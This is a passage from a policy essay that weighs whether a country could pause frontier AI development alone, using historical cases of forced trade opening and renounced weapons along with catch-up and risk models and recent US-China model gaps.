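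Five American warships arrived in Korea in 1871 to seek a treaty. After Korean forts fired on them, American troops stormed the forts, killing more than 240 Koreans and losing three men. The Korean government still refused to negotiate, and the Americans left. Korea stayed closed because the United States did not want Korean trade enough to fight a larger war for it.

Japan was closer to Korea and wanted access more. In September 1875 the Japanese gunboat Unyo approached Ganghwa Island and launched a small boat, "allegedly in search of drinkable water", according to New World Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Ganghwa*. The Korean forts fired, and the Unyo silenced them and attacked another port. Early the next year a Japanese envoy, Kuroda Kiyotaka, arrived with two warships, three troop transports and a liner, and his troops set up four Gatling guns on the island. He demanded an apology and a commercial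 treaty. Korea signed the treaty in February 1876, 22 years after Japan had yielded to Perry.

Grishina notes in *Reevaluating the Circumstances Surrounding the Conclusion of the 1876 Ganghwa Treaty* that Korean historians have traditionally stressed that the government signed against its will. But the regent who had resisted France and the United States had lost power in 1873, and King Gojong was more willing to negotiate. China, Korea's traditional overlord, also advised against a war. The same Japanese fleet might have failed against the regent's government in 1871.

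HKinTexts, an archive of historical documents, reproduces part of the treaty, which opened Busan and two other ports and let Japanese subjects lease land there. Under the treaty, Japanese consuls would try Japanese people accused of crimes in Korea. A further agreement exempted Japanese trade from customs duties, and Korea could not impose them until 1883. Treaties with Western countries in the 1880s added fixed tariffs and most-favoured-nation clauses. Korea did not regain control of its tariffs before Japan annexed it in 1910.

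Siam, now Thailand, yielded to British pressure without being attacked. Britain's envoy, Sir John Bowring, reached Bangkok in 1855, soon after Britain had defeated neighbouring Burma for the second time. King Mongkut, who also saw benefits in trade, agreed to a treaty within weeks. It capped import duties at 3 percent, ended most royal trading monopolies, placed British subjects under their consul's jurisdiction and gave Britain most-favoured-nation treatment. Siam avoided war and kept its independence, but its tariff terms were no better than those of countries that had resisted.

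| Country | Main limit before opening | First treaty | Duty on most imports | Regained tariff control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | European sea trade only at Canton | 1842 | About 5 percent | 1930 |
| Japan | Dutch and Chinese trade only at Nagasaki | 1854 | 5 percent or less from 1866 | 1911 |
| Siam | Royal monopolies and heavy charges | 1855 | 3 percent | 1927 |
| Korea | No Western trade | 1876 | None until 1883, then mostly 5 to 10 percent | Not before annexation in 1910 |

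### Why Japan's seclusion lasted two centuries

Japan's seclusion lasted 214 years before Perry arrived, mainly because few outsiders had both the means and the desire to end it. Japan was months from Europe by sail, and its trade had disappointed some who tried it. The English East India Company closed its Japanese trading post in 1623, before seclusion began, because it was losing money. No powerful neighbour wanted to force its way in either.

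Foreign interest stayed low for most of the period. According to Bernhofen and Brown, Japan allowed one Dutch ship a year, and the number of Chinese junks fell from between 10 and 15 a year at the trade's eighteenth-century height to about 3.5 by the 1820s. Japan's recorded exports rose from 1.2 cents per person a year in the mid-1840s to 17 cents in 1860, the first full year of open trade.

The channel at Nagasaki made the policy easier to maintain. It supplied the shogunate with foreign goods, books and news, and gave the Dutch a reason to accept the restrictions. Around 1830 the Dutch were selling woollen cloth in Japan for two and a half to almost five times its price in Canton, a premium they would have lost if Japan had admitted their competitors. The channel also brought warnings. After China's defeat in 1842, the shogunate withdrew an order to fire on foreign ships and allowed them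 fuel and water. In 1844, the Dutch king wrote to urge Japan to open before others forced it to.

By then, American whalers were working the seas around Japan, and steamships on the way to China needed coal. At least 27 American ships had visited Japan between 1790 and 1853 without opening the country. One commander, James Biddle, came in 1846 with two ships, one carrying 72 guns, and left when the shogunate refused to trade. Perry had steamships and permission to use force. Seclusion had lasted because the pressure on it was weak, and general trade began within six years of that pressure becoming strong.

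### Did Japan give up the gun?

The common claim that Japan largely did without firearms for two centuries comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Perrin argued that the Japanese adopted guns in the sixteenth century, made them in large numbers and improved them, then went back to swords after 1637. Samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior, and the shogunate restricted its manufacture. Perrin presented this as evidence that a society can reverse a military technology. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) praised Perrin's storytelling but rejected his further claim that the case proved a prosperous society could do without economic growth.

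Historians of Japan dispute whether the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reviews Japanese research showing that villagers owned many guns, mostly to hunt or to protect crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. A survey of major parts of the Kumamoto domain counted 1,630 villagers' guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back. The authorities cared more about who could carry swords in public, because swords marked a person's class.

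Perrin was right that gun-making declined. The workshops of Sakai, a major centre, produced 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most about 500 a year by around 1700. Peace reduced demand, but policy also mattered. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes researcher Alexander Astroth's conclusion that the shogunate deliberately ended production and innovation. Production fell most sharply when the shogunate tightened its rules on gun ownership, which supports Astroth's conclusion, although licensed guns remained in use. Japanese officials had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which had replaced matchlocks in Europe, but the design never spread in Japan.

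Japan therefore kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. It could do this because one government was able to control gunsmiths and regional lords throughout the country, and no foreign army was threatening it. This resembles a government stopping its own AI companies from racing each other more than a country holding back while a foreign rival advances. The delay became dangerous when a foreign rival appeared, although Perry's advantage lay more in steamships and shell-firing cannon than in handguns.

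### What seclusion cost Japan

Bernhofen and Brown used Japan's opening to estimate how much income a closed country gives up. They asked how much richer the Japanese would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford the goods that free trade would have let them consume. They could not observe those goods directly, so they calculated an upper limit:

gain as a share of national income ≤ (*p*₁*T*₁ + *p*₂*T*₂ + …) / national income,

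where *p* is the price of each good before opening and *T* is imports of that good minus exports. Suppose Japan exports silk worth 10 coins at its old domestic prices and receives cloth that would have cost 15 coins at those prices. The sum is 5 coins. This is an upper limit because shifting workers from cloth to silk may make silk more expensive to produce, and the sum leaves out that cost.

Bernhofen and Brown used trade records from 1868 to 1875, when tariffs were low but foreign machinery had not yet transformed Japanese industry. They scaled the figures back to the early 1850s by assuming growth of 0.4 percent a year. The gain from trade was 0.219 gold ryo, the currency of the time, per person. Estimates of income per person ranged from about 2.4 to 4.1 ryo, so the gain was between 5.4 and 9.1 percent of income. They concluded that the gain was at most 8 or 9 percent of national income.

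An earlier study by J. Richard Huber suggested a gain of up to 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown objected that Huber's period included years when Japan was importing Western technology, and that his estimate relied on urban workers' wages, which later research found had risen little or even fallen. Almost two-thirds of their own figure comes from woollens, which Japan did not produce, and muskets, whose manufacture there had stagnated.

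This modest figure measures only a one-time gain from exchanging goods. Bernhofen and Brown think the longer-term effects of trade were probably much larger. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and of iron by three-fifths, while Japanese workers still spun cotton by hand. A country can therefore lose little income in any one year and still fall far behind in industry and weapons. An estimate of the cost of an AI pause should include delayed growth as well as sales lost in the first year.

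### How far the comparison holds

The main difference from AI restraint is that these states restricted trade in general rather than a hazard. Opium is a closer comparison because China and Japan both banned it, with different outcomes.

Britain made China pay for the opium China had seized, and China legalised the drug after losing a second round of fighting. The Harris treaty, however, kept Japan's ban on opium. Japanese authorities could seize and destroy any opium above three catties, about four pounds, on an American trading ship. Britain accepted the same ban in its own treaty with Japan that year. The *Treaty of Peace, Amity, and Commerce* of 1844 had also committed the United States not to protect Americans who sold opium in China. The powers that forced these countries to trade could therefore tolerate a ban on a dangerous product when it cost them little. Britain had much more at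 stake in China, where opium sales helped pay for tea and supported the colonial government in India.

Rules on the use and sale of AI cost foreign companies more than a ban on training AI at home would, and current tariff threats target those rules. But Japan's experience with guns shows that a policy nobody abroad opposes can still leave a country weak when a dispute arises over something else.

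A second problem is selection. People remember China, Japan and Korea because their restrictions failed. If ten out of a hundred closed states were forced open, a history of those ten would make failure look certain. Nepal, for example, lost a war to British India in 1816 and had to accept a British representative, yet it kept most other foreigners out until the 1950s. Britain had little reason to change this, since Nepal was a useful buffer and supplied soldiers to Britain's army.

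Studying only countries that were attacked can also hide the effects of pressure, because it leaves out Siam, which conceded because it saw what had happened to its neighbours. A fair test would include every state with similar restrictions, decade by decade, and record who wanted to end the restrictions, how badly, and how long they lasted. Even Korea held out for ten years after the French attack, which may be longer than an AI pause would need to last.

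The attackers also risked little by using force. China could not strike Britain, and Perry risked only a few ships. Attacking a nuclear-armed state or one with a strong ally would be far riskier today, so these cases are weak evidence about whether anyone would use force to end restraint in the United States, China or most of Europe. They are more relevant to a dependent country that has no reliable protector, or whose protector is the state making the demands.

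Perry's limited treaty led to Harris's broader one and then to the lower tariffs of 1866, and most-favoured-nation clauses extended each gain to other powers. A country that exempts one foreign AI developer from a safety rule may likewise face demands for the same exemption from others, even without a formal clause. Japan found concessions much harder to reverse than to make, because it needed the consent of every treaty power. A government that must concede an exemption could reduce this danger by setting it to expire without anyone else's agreement. Neither the 1858 treaty nor the 1866 convention had such a provision.

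## Weapons and technologies that one state gave up while others did not

A country that gives up one weapon or technology while its rivals keep theirs is a closer parallel to AI restraint than the closed economies of East Asia. During the Cold War, the United States gave up biological weapons and a supersonic airliner, Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon, and New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear ships. All four decisions held for decades. A proposal that the United States forgo the hydrogen bomb failed, as did two pauses in nuclear testing.

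### The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers. That October, these advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present still advised against developing it, mainly because using it would kill civilians on a vast scale.

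Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, "our large stock of atomic bombs" would allow a comparably effective reprisal. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The committee also called for faster work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was far from recommending disarmament.

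Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, led by the physicist Edward Teller, thought the Soviets would build one sooner or later. According to Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they believed that forgoing it would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. The commissioners acknowledged that the final decision was not theirs in a memorandum published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950, three months after the committee's report. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later.

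York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later thought that the United States could have safely waited. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. Both may be right, since restraint might have been safe for the United States even if it didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

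Two decades later, President Richard Nixon did give up a weapon on the grounds that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all biological warfare and confined American research to defence, though scientists could still study offensive techniques to learn what to defend against. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the weapons programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work. But commanders doubted that they could control germs on a battlefield, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap enough to help poorer countries threaten a nuclear power, so the United States had reason to discourage everyone from making them. It destroyed its stockpile over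 the next three years.

Under the same memorandum, the United States kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It stopped making new ones in 1969 but resumed in 1987, largely because of the Soviet stockpile. The comparison with biological weapons is unusually clean because both limits began under the same president, when the United States faced the same rival. Few American planners could imagine needing biological weapons in a European war, though they could imagine needing chemical ones.

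The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, later wrote that his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons. The 1969 memorandum on that decision instructed the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet one only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

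American restraint may have lasted partly because the United States did not know the extent of the Soviet biological weapons program. But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In the 1980s the United States openly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but did not resume making biological weapons itself. Renouncing the weapons ended the risk of an American accident or theft but did not remove the Soviet danger.

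### Sweden and New Zealand

Sweden began looking into nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Japan. It was neutral, had large uranium deposits and lay close to the Soviet Union. Its defence researchers worked with a state company developing nuclear power, so that reactors could also supply plutonium for a planned 100 battlefield weapons. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, concludes that by the end of the programme Sweden could have built a bomb within a few years.

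Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured building the bomb, but his Social Democratic Party was split. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how he persuaded the party's leaders in 1956 to postpone the decision, then postponed it again. From 1958 parliament paid only for "protection" research, officially meant to defend Sweden against nuclear attack. The researchers still studied weapon designs, which kept the option open and made the delay acceptable to people who wanted the bomb.

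Opponents used the time to organise. Support among Swedes for nuclear weapons fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent. Military support weakened too, because the army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money and the air force feared losing a new fighter aircraft.

The strongest foreign pressure on Sweden to abstain from nuclear weapons came from the United States. The United States sold enriched uranium cheaply to countries that promised not to use it for weapons, which made it uneconomical for Sweden to run the heavy-water reactors that would have suited a weapons programme. Sweden also came to depend on American missile technology. In 1960 American officials decided to be prepared to help Sweden if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter found no evidence that they told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders came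 to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, while the five existing nuclear powers kept theirs.

Sweden has kept to its decision not to build a nuclear bomb, even after giving up the neutrality that once made one attractive. It joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In October 2025 its chief of defence, Michael Claesson, denied rumours of a new nuclear weapons programme (Allen, 2025, *Sweden’s Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). In November 2026 Sweden and France held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise, which involved no nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*). As Russia has become more threatening, Sweden has sought more protectors and has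 not reconsidered building its own bomb.

New Zealand kept its ban on nuclear ships even after it lost the protection of the United States. David Lange's Labour government took office in 1984, having promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The next year it turned away an American destroyer because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Lange argued that ANZUS, the country's alliance with Australia and the United States, was a conventional alliance, not a nuclear one, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

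Washington worried that a concession to New Zealand could weaken its whole alliance system, because anti-nuclear movements in Australia, Japan and NATO countries wanted similar bans, according to the International Churchill Society. Fisher (1986), in *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that putting the ban into law would in effect destroy the alliance. In August 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand (NZPA, *U.S. suspends treaty tie*) and described the country as "a friend, but not an ally" (quoted by ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history). New Zealand passed the ban into law in 1987 and still has it.

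The threat was weak because New Zealanders saw little to be protected from. Te Ara's *United States and New Zealand*, part of the government's online encyclopedia, traces the policy to the mid-1970s, when the Vietnam War was over and the Cold War seemed to be fading in the region. The suspension caused little public stir, according to the International Churchill Society. The United States also chose not to add trade sanctions, though France had shown that trade pressure could work. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in Auckland in 1985, New Zealand jailed two of them, and France obstructed imports of New Zealand food. In July 1986 the same government that had defied the United States let the agents leave for a French military base in the Pacific, in a settlement that also protected New Zealand's butter sales to Europe.

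The dispute with Washington later eased, partly because the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships under the nuclear initiatives of 1991. An American destroyer visited New Zealand in 2016 under the terms of the ban.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, the Soviet Union had its own project, and the American airline Pan Am had just taken options on six Concordes. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent*, compares the decision to a move in the nuclear arms race. Officials suspected that the aircraft was premature and might lose money, but saw no way out of the competition.

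Kennedy had named three dangers that might justify stopping: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and public disturbance from sonic booms, the explosive noise that a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. All three arose. The aircraft's planned weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. In 1964 the government subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and more than 15,000 people complained. Two reviews for Nixon in 1969 were unfavourable, and one found that the foreign threat behind the project was not materialising. Nixon went ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Nothing obliged a president to act on Kennedy's stopping conditions.

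Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner project after the physicist William Shurcliff and other campaigners had made it an election issue. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. That May the Senate voted 58 to 37 against reviving the project, a wider margin than in March, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that the United States would lose its lead in building aircraft within ten years, but it did not. U.S. airlines dropped their Concorde options in 1973, and a federal ban on civil supersonic flight over land shut Concorde out of most American routes. The United States was such a large market that its own rules made the rival aircraft less valuable.

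Concorde flew until 2003 but never made money for the governments that developed it. Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* disputes the usual view that supersonic travel is bound to be uneconomical and attributes its absence to politics and established businesses. That may be true of later designs, but in 1971 Congress had good reason to think the United States was giving up very little. Congress also withdrew only a subsidy. Boeing was still free to build the aircraft with private money, but nobody offered any.

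### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty bound them, and each could end its pause. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

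On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with two days' notice. It exploded more than 50 devices by early November, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. A series of that size must have taken months to prepare, but the United States had not known when it would begin. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April.

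In March 1962, Kennedy explained why the United States would not simply pause nuclear testing again and stay ready to resume. He said that good scientists would not keep preparing for experiments that might never take place, and that a large laboratory could not remain on standby until a rival broke its word. This argument applies at least as strongly to AI, because a country that pauses training may lose its best researchers even if it keeps its chips.

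In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began a second pause in nuclear testing and invited the United States to join. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that the United States needed to test new and existing warheads, and that neither side could yet verify a ban well enough. Gorbachev extended the pause several times and in 1986 let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. Meanwhile, the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, almost nineteen months after it stopped.

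Better monitoring could have prevented some of the surprise in 1961, but it could not have saved Gorbachev's pause, because everyone could see that the United States was still testing. Each American explosion gave Soviet commanders another reason to object to the pause. Monitoring can reassure a country that its rival is holding back, but if the rival is continuing, seeing this adds to the pressure to resume. A secret programme may even put less strain on the other side's restraint than an open one.

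### Why some renunciations lasted

| Case | Expected usefulness | Substitute or protector | Could it see rivals' conduct? | Cost of reversal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, US, 1949 | Very high | Atomic bombs, which supporters thought inadequate | Tests, but not research | None, as restraint was only advice | Overruled in three months |
| Test pause, 1958–61 | High | Existing weapons | Most explosions, but not preparations | Low | Ended after almost three years |
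| Swedish bomb | High, then disputed | Expected American help | Broadly | Years of work and loss of American cooperation | Held since 1968 |
| Biological weapons, US | Low beside nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | New stocks and, later, breach of a treaty | Held since 1969 |
| Supersonic airliner, US | High prestige, doubtful profit | Ordinary jets | Yes | High, with contracts to restart | Project never revived |
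| Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | High for new warheads | Existing weapons | Yes | Low | Ended after almost nineteen months |
| Nuclear ship ban, New Zealand | Low | Distance from any enemy | Ships visible, weapons aboard unconfirmed | Low in law, high in politics | Held since the mid-1980s |

The clearest difference between the cases is how useful the technology was expected to be. Governments gave up things that they, or their voters, had come to think they could do without. This reasoning could be circular, since people may play down a technology after losing it. But experts had doubted the airliner's economics and the military value of biological weapons before the decisions to give them up, and Swedish opinion turned against the bomb while Sweden could still have built one.

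A substitute made restraint easier only if decision-makers thought it did the same job. In 1949 the United States already had atomic bombs with which to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but Truman was unwilling to rely on them. Restraint also depended on who supported the technology. The hydrogen bomb had determined advocates in Congress and the laboratories, whereas the Swedish armed forces were competing with one another for money.

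Reversal was easiest in the three cases where restraint failed, which suggests that restraint lasts longer when a country has dismantled something or would have to break a treaty. New Zealand is an exception, because a simple parliamentary majority could repeal its ban, but the ban became a matter of national pride and later governments kept it.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, doubt about a technology makes it easier for a state to pause alone. The airliner case fits this model, but the hydrogen bomb case does not. Nobody had a workable design when Truman approved the bomb, but fear that the Soviets might find one first outweighed the doubt. The seven cases cannot establish how much each condition matters, because they were hand-picked and several conditions usually occurred together.

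### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Oppenheimer's committee wanted the government to announce that the hydrogen bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Nobody could say that about frontier AI, because the same model can write software for a hospital and look for weaknesses in a power grid. Most of the technologies that states gave up were weapons that ordinary people never used or bought. The airliner was the exception, and it looked likely to lose money. AI companies have paying customers, investors and many employees who would oppose a halt. American Heritage suggests that the airliner might have survived if more money and jobs had been at stake, and far more of both depend on AI.

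Sweden's nuclear programme is the nearest parallel to AI's mixture of civilian and military uses. American uranium let Sweden keep nuclear power while moving away from the reactors best suited to making bombs. A dependent country could make a similar bargain over AI by using foreign models instead of training its own. The supplier might welcome this, as the United States did in Sweden's case. But the leading country in AI gives up the most by pausing, and no other country can supply it with better models than its own.

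Nuclear weapons give the leading countries a partial substitute for advanced AI, because they can deter an invasion. But they are of little use against a rival that takes over export markets or breaks into computer networks without killing anyone. It is harder to judge whether older AI models and ordinary security measures would be enough against such a rival than it was for Nixon to judge whether the United States could do without biological weapons.

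Rivals' progress in AI is only partly visible. Anyone can examine a publicly released model, much as instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, but a company can train and use a model internally without announcing it. A country that has paused could therefore be surprised, as the United States was when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961. It could also face the kind of pressure Gorbachev faced during his testing moratorium, with each new foreign model strengthening the case at home for resuming development.

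Stopping a training run leaves the chips, the finished models and most of the knowledge intact, so a government could lift a pause about as easily as the nuclear powers lifted theirs. Dismantling data centres would make the decision harder to reverse. Nixon could destroy a stockpile of germs without depriving anyone of a service, but data centres also run the AI services that people already use.

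Erlander postponed Sweden's decision on nuclear weapons while keeping the option open. This worked because nuclear technology moved slowly enough for public opinion to change over a decade. A government would have much less time with AI, and continuing research to preserve the option could produce the capability the government was trying to avoid.

These conditions favour narrow limits. A ban on building AI specifically to design pathogens would resemble the renunciation of biological weapons, since a country would give up little trade or military strength and a nuclear power could still retaliate by other means. A leading country that halted all frontier training would be closer to the position Truman refused to accept in 1950, and it would also lose a civilian industry.

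## How fast a restrained country falls behind

If a leading country halted frontier training, rival models would catch up with its own and pass them, and rival economies might grow faster. The country's ability to sustain the halt would depend on how quickly these losses accumulated.

### How long a lead lasts after a halt

Part of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and results by publication, imitation, hiring or theft. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses this to calculate catch-up time, the months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped.

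In the simple version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G*, it therefore shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month after the leader halts. Starting from *G*₀, the gap after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) × *e*^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, *T*:

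*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the leader advances one unit of capability a month and has a six-month lead, or six units. The follower keeps pace by gaining about 0.8 units a month from copying and 0.2 from its own research. Then *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. It closes the first half of the gap in about four months, but the second half takes about eight because there is less left to copy.

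A leader can keep its lead longer by protecting its secrets. Halving δ raises catch-up time to about 16 months in the simple formula. Gan's full model gives 14.9 months because it includes the follower's own research speeding up as its computing power grows and its AI helps with the work.

The 12-month figure is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and calculated how much copying the two figures imply. Copying must supply 80 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is six months, 94 percent if it is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan presents these numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of any country's position. The formula is still useful because it shows what someone would have to measure.

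A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at speed ν, the gap moves towards (ν − *a*)/δ. The follower never overtakes as long as ν is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. In the example, a leader working at half speed would keep a lead of just over two units indefinitely. But it could only halt safely for a shorter time later, because the follower could then catch up in under seven months. A rival that did all its own research would pass the same half-speed leader after a year.

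In the full model, a leader that normally uses half its computing power to make its AI more capable can keep its lead by using less than 1 percent. This is because the follower's research is slow and because cutting computing power by three-quarters only halves the speed of research. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Being overtaken need not be permanent either. In one run of the model, the follower passes the leader while the leader pauses for 36 months. The leader still reaches the model's most advanced level of AI first, less than four months after restarting, because its stock of chips has kept growing. Regaining the lead would help little if the follower had done something irreversible while it was ahead.

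### Limits that made the world less safe

Gan also simulated how a leader's limits change the risk to everyone when the follower keeps racing. The simulation begins with AI that can do the engineering work of AI research and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there and, with no rival, has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

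Much depends on what happens when one country finishes. Gan's baseline assumes that the first to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by intervening against the other. Alternatively, both could carry on to the end.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | Chance if both programmes continue |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on the risk in any month | 97% | 99% |
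| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Twelve-month pause, freed computing power goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slow development throughout, with a quarter of computing power for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Twelve-month pause, freed computing power goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would cut the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would cut it to 68 percent. But both slow the leader most towards the end, when its AI is most dangerous. The follower catches up during the delay, and two highly dangerous programmes then run side by side. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in a race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule on older models.

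An early pause works better because the models are less dangerous then, and the safety research done during the pause protects everything built later. The effect of timing is less simple when development is slower. If the leader needed 36 months at full speed, its best single pause would start after about 15 months and leave a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent in a race.

The second column of results weakens both findings. If both programmes continue, the ceiling makes no difference, the rule on older models helps slightly, and a pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. So in this model a unilateral pause makes the world much safer only if the leader still finishes first and can then neutralise its rival's AI, which is a demanding condition and an odd one for a policy of restraint.

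### How far ahead the United States is

Gan's six-month lead is close to the measured gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On one of the unseen tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. In competition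 mathematics the two models were within three points of each other.

More recent figures are lower. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

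Such swings are one reason estimates disagree. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in steps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that an analyst can compare a follower's model with the nearest leading model above or below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries, and each method gives a different gap in months.

The gap also varies by field. In a July 2026 test by the British and American governments, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A country worried about hacking may therefore have more time than general tests suggest.

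Percentages can make the gap look smaller than it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent. But a few points on a test can represent months of work, and AI now advances further in a month than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the frontier began advancing almost twice as fast in April 2024.

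All these comparisons use public models. American and Chinese companies may both have better ones in private. A pause on training would leave the leader with whatever it had already built, including unreleased models.

Gan's formula gives the catch-up time *T* for a measured lead of *L* months: *T* = −*L* × ln(1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. The table applies the formula to the range of recent estimates.

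| Lead when the leader halts | No copying | 25% copied | 50% copied | 80% copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 months | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 6 months | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 | 9 | 11 | 16 |

Even the most favourable entry is under a year and a half. The follower's dependence on the leader can double the available time, but it can't extend a lead of a few months to several years.

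### How much followers copy

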